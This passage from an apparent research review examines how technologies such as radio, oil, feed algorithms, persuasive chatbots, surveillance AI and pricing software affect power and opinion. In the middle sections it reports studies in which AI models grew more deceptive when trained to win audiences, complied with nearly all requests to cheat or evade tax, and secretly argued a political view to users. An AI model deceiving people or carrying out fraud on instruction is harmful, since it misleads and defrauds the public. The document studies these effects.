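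The first objection weakens the estimate without showing that it is too high. Random errors in measuring who listened would normally make the effect look smaller than it was, although errors that depend on terrain could push it either way. The prediction test is less damaging than it sounds. Villages differed in violence for many reasons, and a cause that adds 12 per cent could easily be real and still be little help in ranking them. Other evidence should lower confidence more. Danning cites a study that found no link between coverage and killing when it compared whole communes, and another that dates the most extreme broadcasts to after most of the killing. (Danning worked for FIRE, an American free-speech group, whose summary of the article, *Research casts more doubt on the assumption that ‘hate speech’ causes violence*, accepts that some broadcasts helped killers find their victims.)

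The figure of 51,000 is also based on the number of prosecutions. Nyseth Nzitatira, Edgerton and Frizzell (2022), in *Analyzing Participation in the 1994 Genocide in Rwanda*, estimate from court records that between 229,000 and 234,000 people were guilty of violent offences, less than half the number of prosecutions. A tenth of their estimate would be about 23,000. It seems likely that RTLM increased the killing, but the share it caused is much less certain than the original estimate suggests.

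### Oil and governments that don't need workers

Oil production is the closest historical parallel to an economy that can enrich a government without much help from its citizens. It needs far fewer workers per dollar of exports than farming does. If depending on citizens makes governments answer to them, oil money should make governments less democratic.

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, studied 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil and mineral wealth tended to make governments less democratic. Ross considered three explanations and found at least limited support for each. A government with oil can keep taxes low and buy support, which reduces demands for accountability. It can also spend more on police and soldiers. Finally, growth from oil may not bring the social changes that usually accompany growth, such as better education and more specialised work, which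 make people harder to rule without their consent.

*Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2008) found no tendency for countries to become less democratic as they came to depend more on oil or minerals. It followed each country over time, because comparing countries such as Saudi Arabia and Denmark reveals little about the effect of oil when they differ in so many other ways. The version published in 2011 used data going back to 1800.

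Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed those data and concluded that both sides were partly right. They found no strong evidence that oil hindered democracy before the late 1970s, but a strong effect afterwards. No country produced $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, and foreign companies kept most of the profits until the 1970s, when governments nationalised their oil industries and began to collect the money. Many oil producers did become more democratic, which Haber and Menaldo had taken as evidence against a curse, but after 1980 countries without much oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers.

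Researchers still disagree about whether oil impedes democracy. Cassidy (2019), in *The Long-Run Effects of Oil Wealth on Development*, used the location of sedimentary basins, the rock formations in which oil can form, and found that oil production does impede it. This is strong evidence because governments do not choose their geology. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, argue that the effect is mostly confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. They attribute part of it to survivorship bias, because the small Gulf principalities are cases that remained in the data, and they find no general curse after correcting for this. They also note that Mexico and Indonesia democratised despite their oil. Brooks and Kurtz, in *Oil “Rents” and Political Development*, suggest that the field may be further from consensus than it was a decade earlier.

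There is more agreement that oil does less harm where democracy is already strong. *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* compared each of 12 countries with a weighted mix of similar countries that had no oil shock. Most of the 12 became less democratic in the long run, but those that had been highly democratic before the shock did not. Bergougui and Murshed (2020) studied 100 developing countries and found apparent evidence of a curse only when they did not account for earlier institutions. In *Ballots over Barrels*, Swenson and Schmoll find that oil has not transformed Guyana's politics in the way the theory predicts, though the country has produced oil only since 2019.

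These findings support a limited version of the argument about automation. Money that does not depend on citizens probably helps existing autocrats survive, and democracies with strong institutions can usually withstand it. But oil is an incomplete test, because it replaces taxpayers while the ruler still needs soldiers, officials and oil workers. The Shah of Iran had enormous oil revenues in 1978, but his oil workers went on strike that autumn and exports had stopped by the end of December. In February the army declared itself neutral, and his government fell the same day.

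### Mass armies and the people who served in them

Some technologies made rulers need more people. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2014) studied 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000 and found that railways made much larger armies possible, because states could move and feed more soldiers. In the late twentieth century, missiles and precision weapons made such armies less useful.

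Scheve and Stasavage think mass armies led governments to tax the rich, because conscripting the poor made it harder to justify sparing the wealth of the rich. The top rate of income tax in the United States rose from 7 per cent in 1915 to 77 per cent in 1918, and rates generally rose much less in countries that stayed out of the First World War. In *Democracy, War, and Wealth* (2012), they compared changes in inheritance tax across countries between 1816 and 2000. Mass mobilisation was followed by substantially higher top rates. Extending the vote had little effect, which is surprising because poorer voters might be expected to tax large fortunes even in peacetime.

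The evidence on voting rights is weaker. Swedish campaigners demanded "one man, one vote, one gun", and Sweden extended the vote to nearly all men in 1909, eight years after introducing modern conscription. Britain's reform of 1918 almost tripled the electorate, from about 8 million to 21 million. Parliament was plainly rewarding service, since it let servicemen vote at 19 instead of 21 and took the vote away from many conscientious objectors for five years.

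But New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without a mass war, and the Soviet Union raised one of the largest armies in history without giving its soldiers any real political choice. More than a million Indians served in the First World War, but India received only limited reforms. Black Americans fought in both world wars, yet many in the South could not vote until 1965. Serving in an army gave people a claim on the state, but they still needed parties, courts or a parliament to press it. The tax evidence also comes largely from the two world wars, which brought huge debts and fear of revolution as well as conscription.

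The period after governments came to need fewer soldiers is at least as relevant to automation. The United States ended conscription in 1973. Its top income tax rate fell from 70 per cent in 1980 to 28 per cent in 1988, for several reasons, but no group of citizens lost the vote because the army no longer needed them. Political rights seem to outlast the military need that helped produce them, at least for half a century in a country with independent courts and regular elections. This is somewhat reassuring about automation, but the government still needed those citizens as workers and taxpayers.

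### Why earlier concentrations of power ended

Company rule in India lasted about a century, Nazi rule lasted 12 years, and the government that carried out the Rwandan genocide lasted about 100 days. None of them needed AI to gain power or do enormous harm. All three ended, but these cases cannot establish that concentrations of power correct themselves.

Historical examples exaggerate how often misaligned institutions gain great power, partly because people choose cases that are famous for a dramatic rise. The Swedish East India Company traded with China for most of the period from 1731 to 1813. Its ships were similar to those of the companies that conquered territory, and it had access to similar guns, but it governed nobody. Including companies like it would make conquest look like a much less likely result of giving merchants a monopoly and cannon.

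Choosing cases that are over has the opposite effect, because it leaves out concentrations of power that lasted. After enough generations, people might not even think of these as concentrations. In much of the Americas and Australia, colonists took land and authority from Indigenous peoples centuries ago, and their successors still hold most of both. A concentration of power can also end too late for the people who most needed it to end, as happened in Bengal and Rwanda.

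Still, in each case the end of power depended on what many people were willing to do. Parliament could restrain the East India Company because the Company needed loans, a charter and British troops, and the rebellion that ended its rule began among its own soldiers. In Leipzig in October 1989, about 70,000 people marched against East Germany's government, and the security forces held their fire. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. The Nazi and Rwandan governments kept enough helpers to go on killing until foreign armies stopped the first and a rebel army stopped the second. The leaders of those armies also had to recruit, feed and persuade their soldiers.

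A ruler's dependence on soldiers and officials gives opponents an opportunity, but they often can't use it. North Korea's ruling family has kept them obedient for three generations. A ruler's fall also doesn't guarantee a better government. In Iran, the 1979 revolution replaced the Shah's authoritarian government with another one. But all these rulers had to worry about whether people would obey the next order, so there is no historical evidence of how long a government could last without that worry.

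## Controlled experiments on feeds, delegation and persuasion

Adena and colleagues had to estimate the effect of Nazi radio from the locations of hills and transmitters, because access to the broadcasts was not random. Researchers who study newer technology can randomly assign people to a feed, a chatbot or something else, and then compare the groups. If the groups are large, they will be alike in most other respects, so the assignment probably explains any later difference between them.

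These experiments mostly last weeks or months, and their participants are volunteers. Many of the effects are small, so researchers often express them in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people normally differ. If opinions follow a bell curve, a person in the middle who shifts by 0.1 SD ends up above 54 per cent of the population, and one who shifts by 0.5 SD ends up above 69 per cent.

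### How engagement-based ranking works

A platform that ranks posts by engagement predicts how a user will react to each post and combines those predictions into a single score. In April 2023 Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of reaction, including reposting, replying and staying on a post for at least two minutes, according to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023).

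Suppose a feed scores posts by counting a like as 1 and a reply as 10 (the weights are invented). A calm post that 5 per cent of users would like and 0.1 per cent would reply to scores 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.06. An infuriating post that 2 per cent would like and 1 per cent would reply to scores 0.02 + 0.10 = 0.12, so the feed ranks it first although fewer people like it. Engagement is a proxy for what users want to see, and it fails when people react to things they would rather not have seen.

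Milli and colleagues tested whether this happens. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected the first ten posts the algorithm would have shown each user, along with the ten most recent posts from accounts that user followed. Participants rated all the posts in random order. Since the chronological posts reflected each user's choice of accounts, the comparison showed what the algorithm added.

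The political posts selected by the algorithm expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.75 standard deviations (SD). Its selection was also more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 SD, and left readers feeling worse about those opponents, by 0.17 SD. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's posts overall (0.06 SD), but they liked its political posts less than the chronological ones (0.18 SD). Yet Twitter's own tests had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform.

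Asking people what they want would solve only part of the problem, because a feed can serve its users better and still do little for the people they dislike. Milli and colleagues re-ranked the posts in each user's feed by whether the user had said they wanted to see more like them. The new feeds contained less anger, but largely because they dropped posts from the other political side. Hostility towards that side remained about as common.

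The audit covers Twitter in early 2023, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. It measured how people felt just after reading a post, which may be only weakly related to what they believe a month later.

### Switching the algorithm off, and on

Researchers had already looked for longer-lasting effects on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. Some critics of Facebook, including former employee Frances Haugen, had suggested a chronological feed as an improvement, according to Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies*. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, tested this by switching randomly chosen users to a chronological feed for three months. The study covered about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, according to Princeton SPIA's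 *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023).

People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but less uncivil content on Facebook. There was no detectable change in their political attitudes or in their affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. In a related experiment, the researchers removed reshared posts from some users' Facebook feeds. Those users saw much less political news and knew less of it, but were no less polarised.

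Meta, which owns both platforms, helped to run the studies. The academics had the final say over what they published, and Meta could reject a proposed design only if it was illegal, impractical or a threat to privacy, according to Princeton SPIA. Nearly everyone in the experiment had presumably been using the algorithm beforehand, so the researchers could test only what happens when it is removed. The results therefore don't show that feed algorithms have no effect on politics.

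Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the effects of switching between algorithmic and chronological feeds in both directions. In the summer of 2023, X let its users choose between the two. Working independently of X, the researchers paid American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 who completed the final survey, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed before the experiment and 3,759 the algorithmic one. Within each group, the researchers compared people assigned to switch feeds with people assigned to keep the same one.

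| Outcome | Effect of switching the algorithm on | Effect of switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Puts issues that Republicans stress first | +4.7 points | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

None of the effects in the right-hand column is distinguishable from zero. Neither switch affected party loyalty or affective polarisation, which agrees with the Meta result. The effects of switching on are also uncertain. For example, the effect for the Trump investigations could plausibly be anywhere between about 1 and 10 points.

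The difference between the columns is unlikely to be due to chance. A combined measure of all the political opinions rose by 0.12 SD, in the conservative direction, when the algorithm was switched on. If switching it off had undone this, the measure should have fallen by about as much. Instead it rose by 0.02 SD, which is indistinguishable from no change, even though the group that had the algorithm switched off was three times as large.

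Gauthier and colleagues trace the asymmetry partly to the accounts people follow. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed contained more posts by political activists, somewhat more conservative posts, and less than half as many posts from news organisations. People who switched to the algorithmic feed began following conservative activists. Posts from followed accounts also appear in the chronological feed, so switching the algorithm off doesn't remove them.

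This would explain the Meta result. By 2020, Facebook's algorithm could already have influenced whom people followed and what they thought, and three months without it would not have reversed those effects. But the result would look the same if the algorithm had never influenced anyone. Only an experiment that switches the algorithm on for people who haven't been using it could distinguish between these explanations, and such people are hard to find.

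The two groups on X also differed before the experiment. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated, and used X more for news. Adjusting for such differences didn't remove the asymmetry, but people who seek out a setting may differ in ways no survey recorded. They might be easier to influence with unfamiliar posts.

If the explanation is right, the algorithm's effects may persist after it is switched off, so a regulator who forced a platform to switch it off might find that little changed. This is still far from lock-in, because anyone can unfollow an account in seconds, although people in the experiment mostly didn't undo the change. Seven weeks is also too short to show whether the opinions would have lasted for years.

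The experiment doesn't show what anyone at X intended. Elon Musk, who owns X, endorsed Trump about a year after the experiment ended, but an algorithm optimised only for engagement would also favour conservative posts if they attracted more reactions. Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study that found Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016, long before Musk bought the platform.

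### Changing what the algorithm rewards

A platform can also keep its algorithm but change which posts it ranks highly. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) re-ranked hostile partisan posts in people's X feeds. After ten days with fewer such posts near the top, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other party had narrowed by about 2 degrees on a 100-point scale.

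Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a much longer test, spanning the 2024 US election. Some of the 9,386 participants kept their usual Facebook, Reddit and X feeds, while a browser extension gave the others one of five alternatives for up to six months. One alternative favoured posts that both Republicans and Democrats were likely to value, and another added news from reliable sources. On average, the alternatives narrowed the warmth gap by 1.5 degrees. The gap in the United States has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year over recent decades, so the reduction was equivalent to two or three years of growth.

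Only three of the ten outcomes the researchers had planned to study changed detectably. If none of the feeds had an effect and the outcomes were independent, ten tests at the usual threshold would produce at least one false positive about 40 per cent of the time. The polarisation result is more believable than that suggests, because Piccardi and colleagues had found a similar result. Still, the participants leaned Democratic, and the extension worked only on desktop computers.

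Platforms choose the ranking, so the effect on their engagement matters as much as the benefit. Active time fell by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, and rose by 19 on X. Stray and colleagues take this as a sign that platforms could reduce polarisation while keeping a business model that depends on engagement. That seems right for X. But on a platform with a billion daily users, losing 22 seconds from each would add up to about six million hours of attention a day, which a company that sells advertising would notice. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences, so users might not demand the change either.

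### Training a model to win an audience

Feeds select among posts that people have already written. A company can go further and train an AI model to write whatever wins. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, did this with two small open-weight models, Qwen and Llama. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. Training worked as follows:

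1. The model writes two messages about the same product, candidate or story.
2. Another AI model, playing 20 different people, reads both messages and gives each person's preference and reasons.
3. The researchers train the first model on the message that the majority preferred.

In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the simulated people's reasons. The trained models then competed against their untrained versions on new material, and another AI model checked their messages for false or harmful content. The models had instructions to be truthful throughout.

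According to the paper's summary, sales rose by 6.3 per cent and deceptive marketing by 14.0 per cent; vote share rose by 4.9 per cent and disinformation by 22.3 per cent; and on social media, engagement rose by 7.5 per cent and disinformation by 188.6 per cent.

These numbers make the effects sound larger than they are. The 6.3 per cent means that simulated customers chose the trained model's pitch 56.3 per cent of the time instead of half the time; it doesn't measure money. Disinformation rose by 188.6 per cent, from 1.66 per cent of posts to 4.79 per cent. The sales and election pairs each combine results from different training runs. In the election pair, the increase in votes comes from Llama and the increase in disinformation from Qwen. The following table groups the results by model, all with text feedback.

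| Task | Model | Contests won against untrained version | Misleading messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |

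Misleading messages became more common in five of the six rows, so the general claim holds. But they were less closely tied to success than the word "bargain" implies. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but hardly sold better, while Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate. Without a comparison model trained for just as long on randomly picked messages, we can't rule out that some of the extra falsehood came from the training itself rather than the audience's taste.

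El and Zou also checked one result with real people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 per cent. This is close to the simulated figure, so the simulated customers were at least somewhat realistic. But the participants only said which description would make them more likely to buy, and nobody ran the same check for elections or social media.

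A simulated audience also never experiences the consequences of its choice. In one example, the trained model described a watch case as silicone although the product information didn't mention the material. A real customer who received something else could return it, leave a bad review or complain to a regulator. Leaving out these consequences probably exaggerates how well deception works when buyers can inspect what they bought. The omission matters less in politics, where a voter may never discover that a claim was false. But real voters hear replies from the other side and often already support a party. One AI model also played all 20 people, so a message could win by appealing to that model's peculiarities.

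### Leaving the dishonest part to a machine

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied people who could gain from a false report and could have a machine make it, whereas nobody asked El and Zou's models for falsehoods. Participants watched ten rolls of a die on a screen and reported the results. For each roll, they earned the number they reported in cents. The rolls totaled 35, so an honest person earned 35 cents and someone who reported ten sixes earned 60.

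Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and others gave instructions to a simple program. Across two experiments with about 1,400 people, honesty depended heavily on the form of the instruction:

| Who reported, and on what instruction | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| The participant, without a machine | 95% |
| A machine, following a rule for each possible roll | about 75% |
| A machine, trained on example data that the participant chose | about 50% |
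| A machine, set on a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | about 15% |

Someone who turns a dial towards profit can tell himself that the machine worked out the rest, unlike someone who writes "if the die shows 1, report 6" and knows exactly what he has ordered. Part of the drop to 15 per cent may come from the dial itself, since only one of its seven positions counted as honest, and a participant who stopped one notch short of full accuracy counted as a partial cheat. But the overall pattern also held when the researchers compared the size of the reported numbers, so the classification can't explain the whole drop.

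This is uncomfortable for anyone running an organisation, because managers mostly give vague instructions. "Raise sales" is much closer to a setting on the dial than to a list of rules, and so were Wells Fargo's targets.

In further experiments, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human agent and for an AI model. About a quarter of the instructions called for some cheating, and people asked AI models to cheat no more often than they asked humans. When told to cheat as much as possible, human agents complied only about 25 to 40 per cent of the time, depending on the task, even though refusing cost them money. In the die-roll task, by contrast, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98 per cent of the time and Llama 3.3 79 per cent. In another task, agents declared income subject to a 35 per cent tax that went to the Red Cross, and the AI models complied with about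 60 per cent of requests for full evasion.

Warnings reduced the cheating, but general warnings had little effect on the newer models. The most effective warning forbade misreporting die rolls, and the researchers had to add it to the end of the user's message. A developer can't write such a warning for every possible fraud, and a user who wants the fraud won't add one. Köbis and colleagues would rather avoid interfaces that let people claim not to know how the machine will interpret their instructions.

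These AI models date from 2023 and 2024, so the 98 per cent is weak evidence about current ones. The finding about people should last longer, though an experiment with stakes of 25 cents can't show how many would cheat for a fortune. Nor does the human refusal rate carry over to soldiers or officials, who risk far more by refusing and may have much stronger reasons to refuse. But the experiment does isolate the restraint that a ruler or a company removes by replacing people with an obedient machine. Most of the human agents refused to do something wrong for a stranger when nobody was threatening them and little money was at stake.

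### Open persuasion

Political campaigns and charities need helpers too, and human canvassers are slow and expensive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several kinds of human persuader in almost 19,000 text conversations. In most of them, a British participant rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes and rated it again. Participants weren't told whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

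The AI models raised agreement by about 14 points more than a non-political conversation did. They beat ordinary people by 8.2 points, the winners of a persuasion tournament by 5.6 and professional canvassers by 5.9. They also beat elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points, although the debaters had helped choose the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing.

The AI's advantage came more from quantity than eloquence. A typical AI reply had 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers slowed the AI and shortened its messages to match, its lead over the debaters disappeared, although by then the debaters had also been coached. The limits cut the AI's checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Groups of persuaders that made more claims changed more minds, whether or not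 the claims were true. Participants' suspicion that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false. This makes El and Zou's results for politics more worrying, since real audiences may not punish falsehood either, at least within a single conversation.

The effect extended to donations. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity raised it by 7 pence.

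Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a second donation decision after four and a half months.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest two ways such persuasion could concentrate influence. The best systems may go to whoever can pay for them. Even if everyone has equal access, the companies that build the systems can decide which positions the systems will argue for. Cheap persuasion could also help small charities compete with rich ones. All of these effects depend on getting people into a conversation, and the participants here were paid to have one.

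### Hidden persuasion

A company could also influence people without their knowledge or consent, which is more frightening. A crude version occurred in May 2025, when the chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and people noticed. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a subtler attempt would work better.

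Researchers built a chatbot with web search, voice and other common features, and had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks so that they would come to trust it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The others used an ordinary version, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

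Eight weeks of hidden argument shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for one open conversation. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by 1 percentage point with the hidden argument and by 21 points with the open conversation. The 1-point estimate is uncertain, with a plausible range from 1.6 points away from the position argued for to 3.7 points toward it.

The chatbot rarely had a chance to make its argument. After five weeks only a third of the people with the secret version had come across the subject, so the researchers added an economics story and suggested topics to everyone's home page. Even then, four in ten never encountered it, and it came up in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations. This rarity does not fully explain the small effect. Among people who did receive the argument, the estimated effect was still only 0.07 SD, and people whose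 habits gave the chatbot more chances to make it were no more persuaded. The argument was a passing remark of about 54 words, which is much weaker than a whole conversation.

Timing probably exaggerates the contrast. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, whereas some of the hidden remarks were weeks old by the final survey. If the 21 points faded as quickly as the effects that Hackenburg and colleagues measured, only about 3 would remain after ten months. The comparison is rough because the topics and countries differ, but it suggests that one open conversation isn't a reliable way to change opinion across a country either.

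People with the secret version were slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and to say it was trying to persuade them. They were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, though they used it about as much during the study. A company that wanted a larger effect would have to raise its subject more often or argue harder, and either would be easier to detect. Outsiders could also detect hidden persuasion by regularly asking the chatbot the same questions and comparing the answers.

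Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it, and they expect smaller effects in a high-profile election. Even so, if one voter in a hundred switched from one candidate to the other, the margin between them would change by two points, enough to decide a close race. A determined company could also train the model itself to be more persuasive, whereas the study only added instructions. And the participants, unlike users of an ordinary chatbot, knew that they were in a study and might see persuasive material.

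The experiments therefore give little evidence that chatbots could secretly change whole populations' opinions with occasional remarks. Feeds look more worrying, because X's algorithm moved the combined measure of political opinion by 0.12 SD in seven weeks, more than three times as far as the hidden chatbot moved its users in eight. The comparison is loose, because X seems to have influenced mainly Republicans and independents, who were already receptive, whereas the chatbot always argued against its user. But a feed's influence doesn't depend on a relevant topic coming up, since the feed selects everything the user sees. Chatbots increasingly select what people see too, when asked for news or sources. Velez and colleagues didn't test a chatbot that slanted its choice of sources, and they think the effects could be larger.

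## Statistical evidence on surveillance, markets and access to AI

Researchers can't run experiments on police forces or national economies, so they work from the records that governments and companies leave behind.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

Chinese police buy much of their facial-recognition software from private companies. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) used those purchases to test whether AI helps an autocratic government keep control and whether such a government's spending helps the AI industry.

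They measured unrest by counting protests, demands and threats in a database of news reports, and found 9,267 in China between 2014 and 2020. Out of about three million government contracts, they identified 28,023 in which police and other security agencies bought from facial-recognition companies. In one 2018 contract, a city police department in Heilongjiang ordered a system covering at least 30 million people, roughly the population of the province. They measured innovation by counting the new software that companies registered with a ministry.

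When a Chinese prefecture (an area about the size of a large city and its surroundings) had one standard deviation (SD) more unrest than usual, its security agencies signed 0.20 SD more AI contracts in the next quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly beforehand. But a local boom or slump could affect both protests and police budgets, so Beraja and colleagues also looked at unrest that depended on the weather. When people were protesting elsewhere in China, local weather affected whether people in a given prefecture protested too. Unrest predicted this way led to a larger increase in purchases, about 0.35 to 0.38 SD. Weather alone did not predict purchases, which makes it less likely that storms were affecting police budgets in some other way.

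It is harder to tell whether the technology worked, because police buy AI where unrest is common, and a simple comparison could make AI look like a cause of protest. Beraja and colleagues tested whether weather that usually brings people out to protest had less effect where police had already accumulated more AI. A one-standard-deviation increase in police AI cut the effect by about a quarter. The effect fell by more than half where police had accumulated more AI and high-resolution cameras together, while cameras alone made no detectable difference. AI bought by bodies such as public hospitals and schools also made no detectable difference, so the result probably doesn't just reflect modern, well-run places having fewer protests.

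This is the least secure step. The estimate of a quarter is compatible with anything from almost no effect to about a half. Police also didn't acquire AI at random, and those who bought it may have changed their tactics in other ways, although accounting for police hiring hardly altered the result. If surveillance discouraged people from talking to reporters, the count of news reports would fall even if unrest did not. Beraja and colleagues answer that Chinese censors have generally tolerated reports of local unrest.

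A year after buying AI, police departments were hiring fewer people, and more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is some of the most direct evidence that AI reduces the number of people a government needs for political control. But police forces are still far from operating without people, and desk officers can also leak information or refuse orders.

The companies benefited as well. Two years after its first security contract from a prefecture with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6 per cent. Some of these were for commercial customers. Contracts with other public bodies in the same places had a smaller effect, and companies became three times as likely to start exporting. One likely reason is that police contracts give companies access to data, such as street video, that they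 can use to train other products. A company that only wants to sell better software to shops therefore has a commercial reason to help the police watch protesters. (A count of registered software says little about quality, though companies with more of it also had higher market values.)

Beraja and colleagues don't claim that China owes its stability mainly to AI, and their data end in 2020. In November 2022, protests against COVID restrictions spread through some of the most closely watched cities in the world, including Shanghai and Beijing, and the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks. Surveillance can make small protests rarer without stopping a large one, because each participant in a large protest can hope there are too many people to punish.

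### Who buys surveillance technology

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, compiled 1,636 international deals from 2008 to 2021. China had the most, with 250 (about 15 per cent), and the United States had 215. A government that one country turns away therefore has many other sellers to try. Of the 23 American companies in the data, three (IBM, Microsoft and Google) had announced policies restricting such sales.

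China, however, was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy, compared with its exports of other advanced technologies. American exports did not show this pattern. Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy surveillance AI from China in years of unrest, by 7 to 10 percentage points for each extra standard deviation of unrest. The increase didn't appear in the years before or after the unrest, or in mature democracies.

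Elections tended to become less free and fair in the autocracies and weak democracies that bought Chinese systems during unrest. Beraja and colleagues think it more likely that the purchases and the decline were both part of a government's attempt to tighten control than that the technology caused the decline. The decline was about as large, though less certain, in countries that bought from the United States, which suggests that the buyer's intentions matter more than the seller's nationality.

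They also found that only 1 of the 21 countries that had imported more AI during unrest later became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of the 23 that had imported less. This is the closest statistic to a measure of lock-in, but only six countries became consolidated democracies. If those six had been distributed at random among the 44, at most one would have been among the 21 heavier importers about 11 per cent of the time.

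The data come largely from companies' own announcements, which leave out anything the companies prefer not to disclose. The data also include some fairly harmless deals, such as a German company's sale of security equipment for the bridge between Hong Kong, Zhuhai and Macao.

### Petrol stations that stop competing

Pricing software offers a cleaner test of whether technology increases the harm from an ordinary incentive. Every petrol station owner would like to charge more, but competition normally prevents it. Germany requires stations to report price changes, so researchers can see nearly all of them.

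Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) couldn't see which petrol stations used the software, so in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* they inferred adoption from sudden changes in behaviour. They tracked how often a station changed its price in a day, how fast it reacted to rivals, and how strongly it responded to crude oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures shifted abruptly within four weeks. About 20 per cent of stations met this test, mostly around mid-2017, when the software became widely available.

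Stations that adopt the technology may differ from those that don't, perhaps by having more ambitious managers. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from how many other stations of its brand had adopted, reasoning that headquarters often helps pay for new technology. This method works only if headquarters didn't change something else about pricing at the same time.

The published abstract says that margins rose only at stations with local competitors, and in markets with two or three stations only if all of them adopted. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, put numbers on this in a summary also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. Adoption raised margins by roughly 15 per cent overall, and by almost 40 per cent where every station in a small market had adopted, compared with markets where none had. (A 2024 talk by Ershov, described by MSI (2024),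 a marketing research institute, gave 30 per cent for the second figure.)

How much a fuel station gains by cutting its price depends on how quickly its rival responds. In an invented example, two stations each sell 1,000 litres an hour at a margin of 10 cents a litre, so each earns €100 an hour. If one cuts its price by a cent and takes all the customers, it earns €180 an hour until the other matches the cut. It gains an extra €800 if the rival's manager takes ten hours to notice, but only €20 if the rival's software responds in 15 minutes. Both stations then earn €90 an hour, so with the faster response the price-cutter is worse off overall after two more hours. Neither station gains much by cutting prices if both have fast software, but if only one has it, that station can still profitably undercut its slower rival.

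The German data fit this account. Where all stations had adopted the software, they became more likely to answer a rival's price cut immediately with one of their own, but no more likely to follow a price rise. Nobody has to agree to anything, or even understand what the software has learned. Clark and Ershov know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the companies involved, and point out that adopting such software independently would be legal in most countries.

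Other markets may work differently. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) calls the evidence that pricing algorithms raise prices "substantial" and cites a study in which faster pricing by only some sellers raised every seller's prices.

In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) followed American apartment buildings from 2005 to 2019. By 2019, about a quarter of the buildings used pricing software. Buildings with the software charged lower rents than similar buildings during the recession of 2008–10 and higher rents in the recovery. Part of the software's effect, then, is to make rents respond faster to the market, which helped some tenants during the recession.

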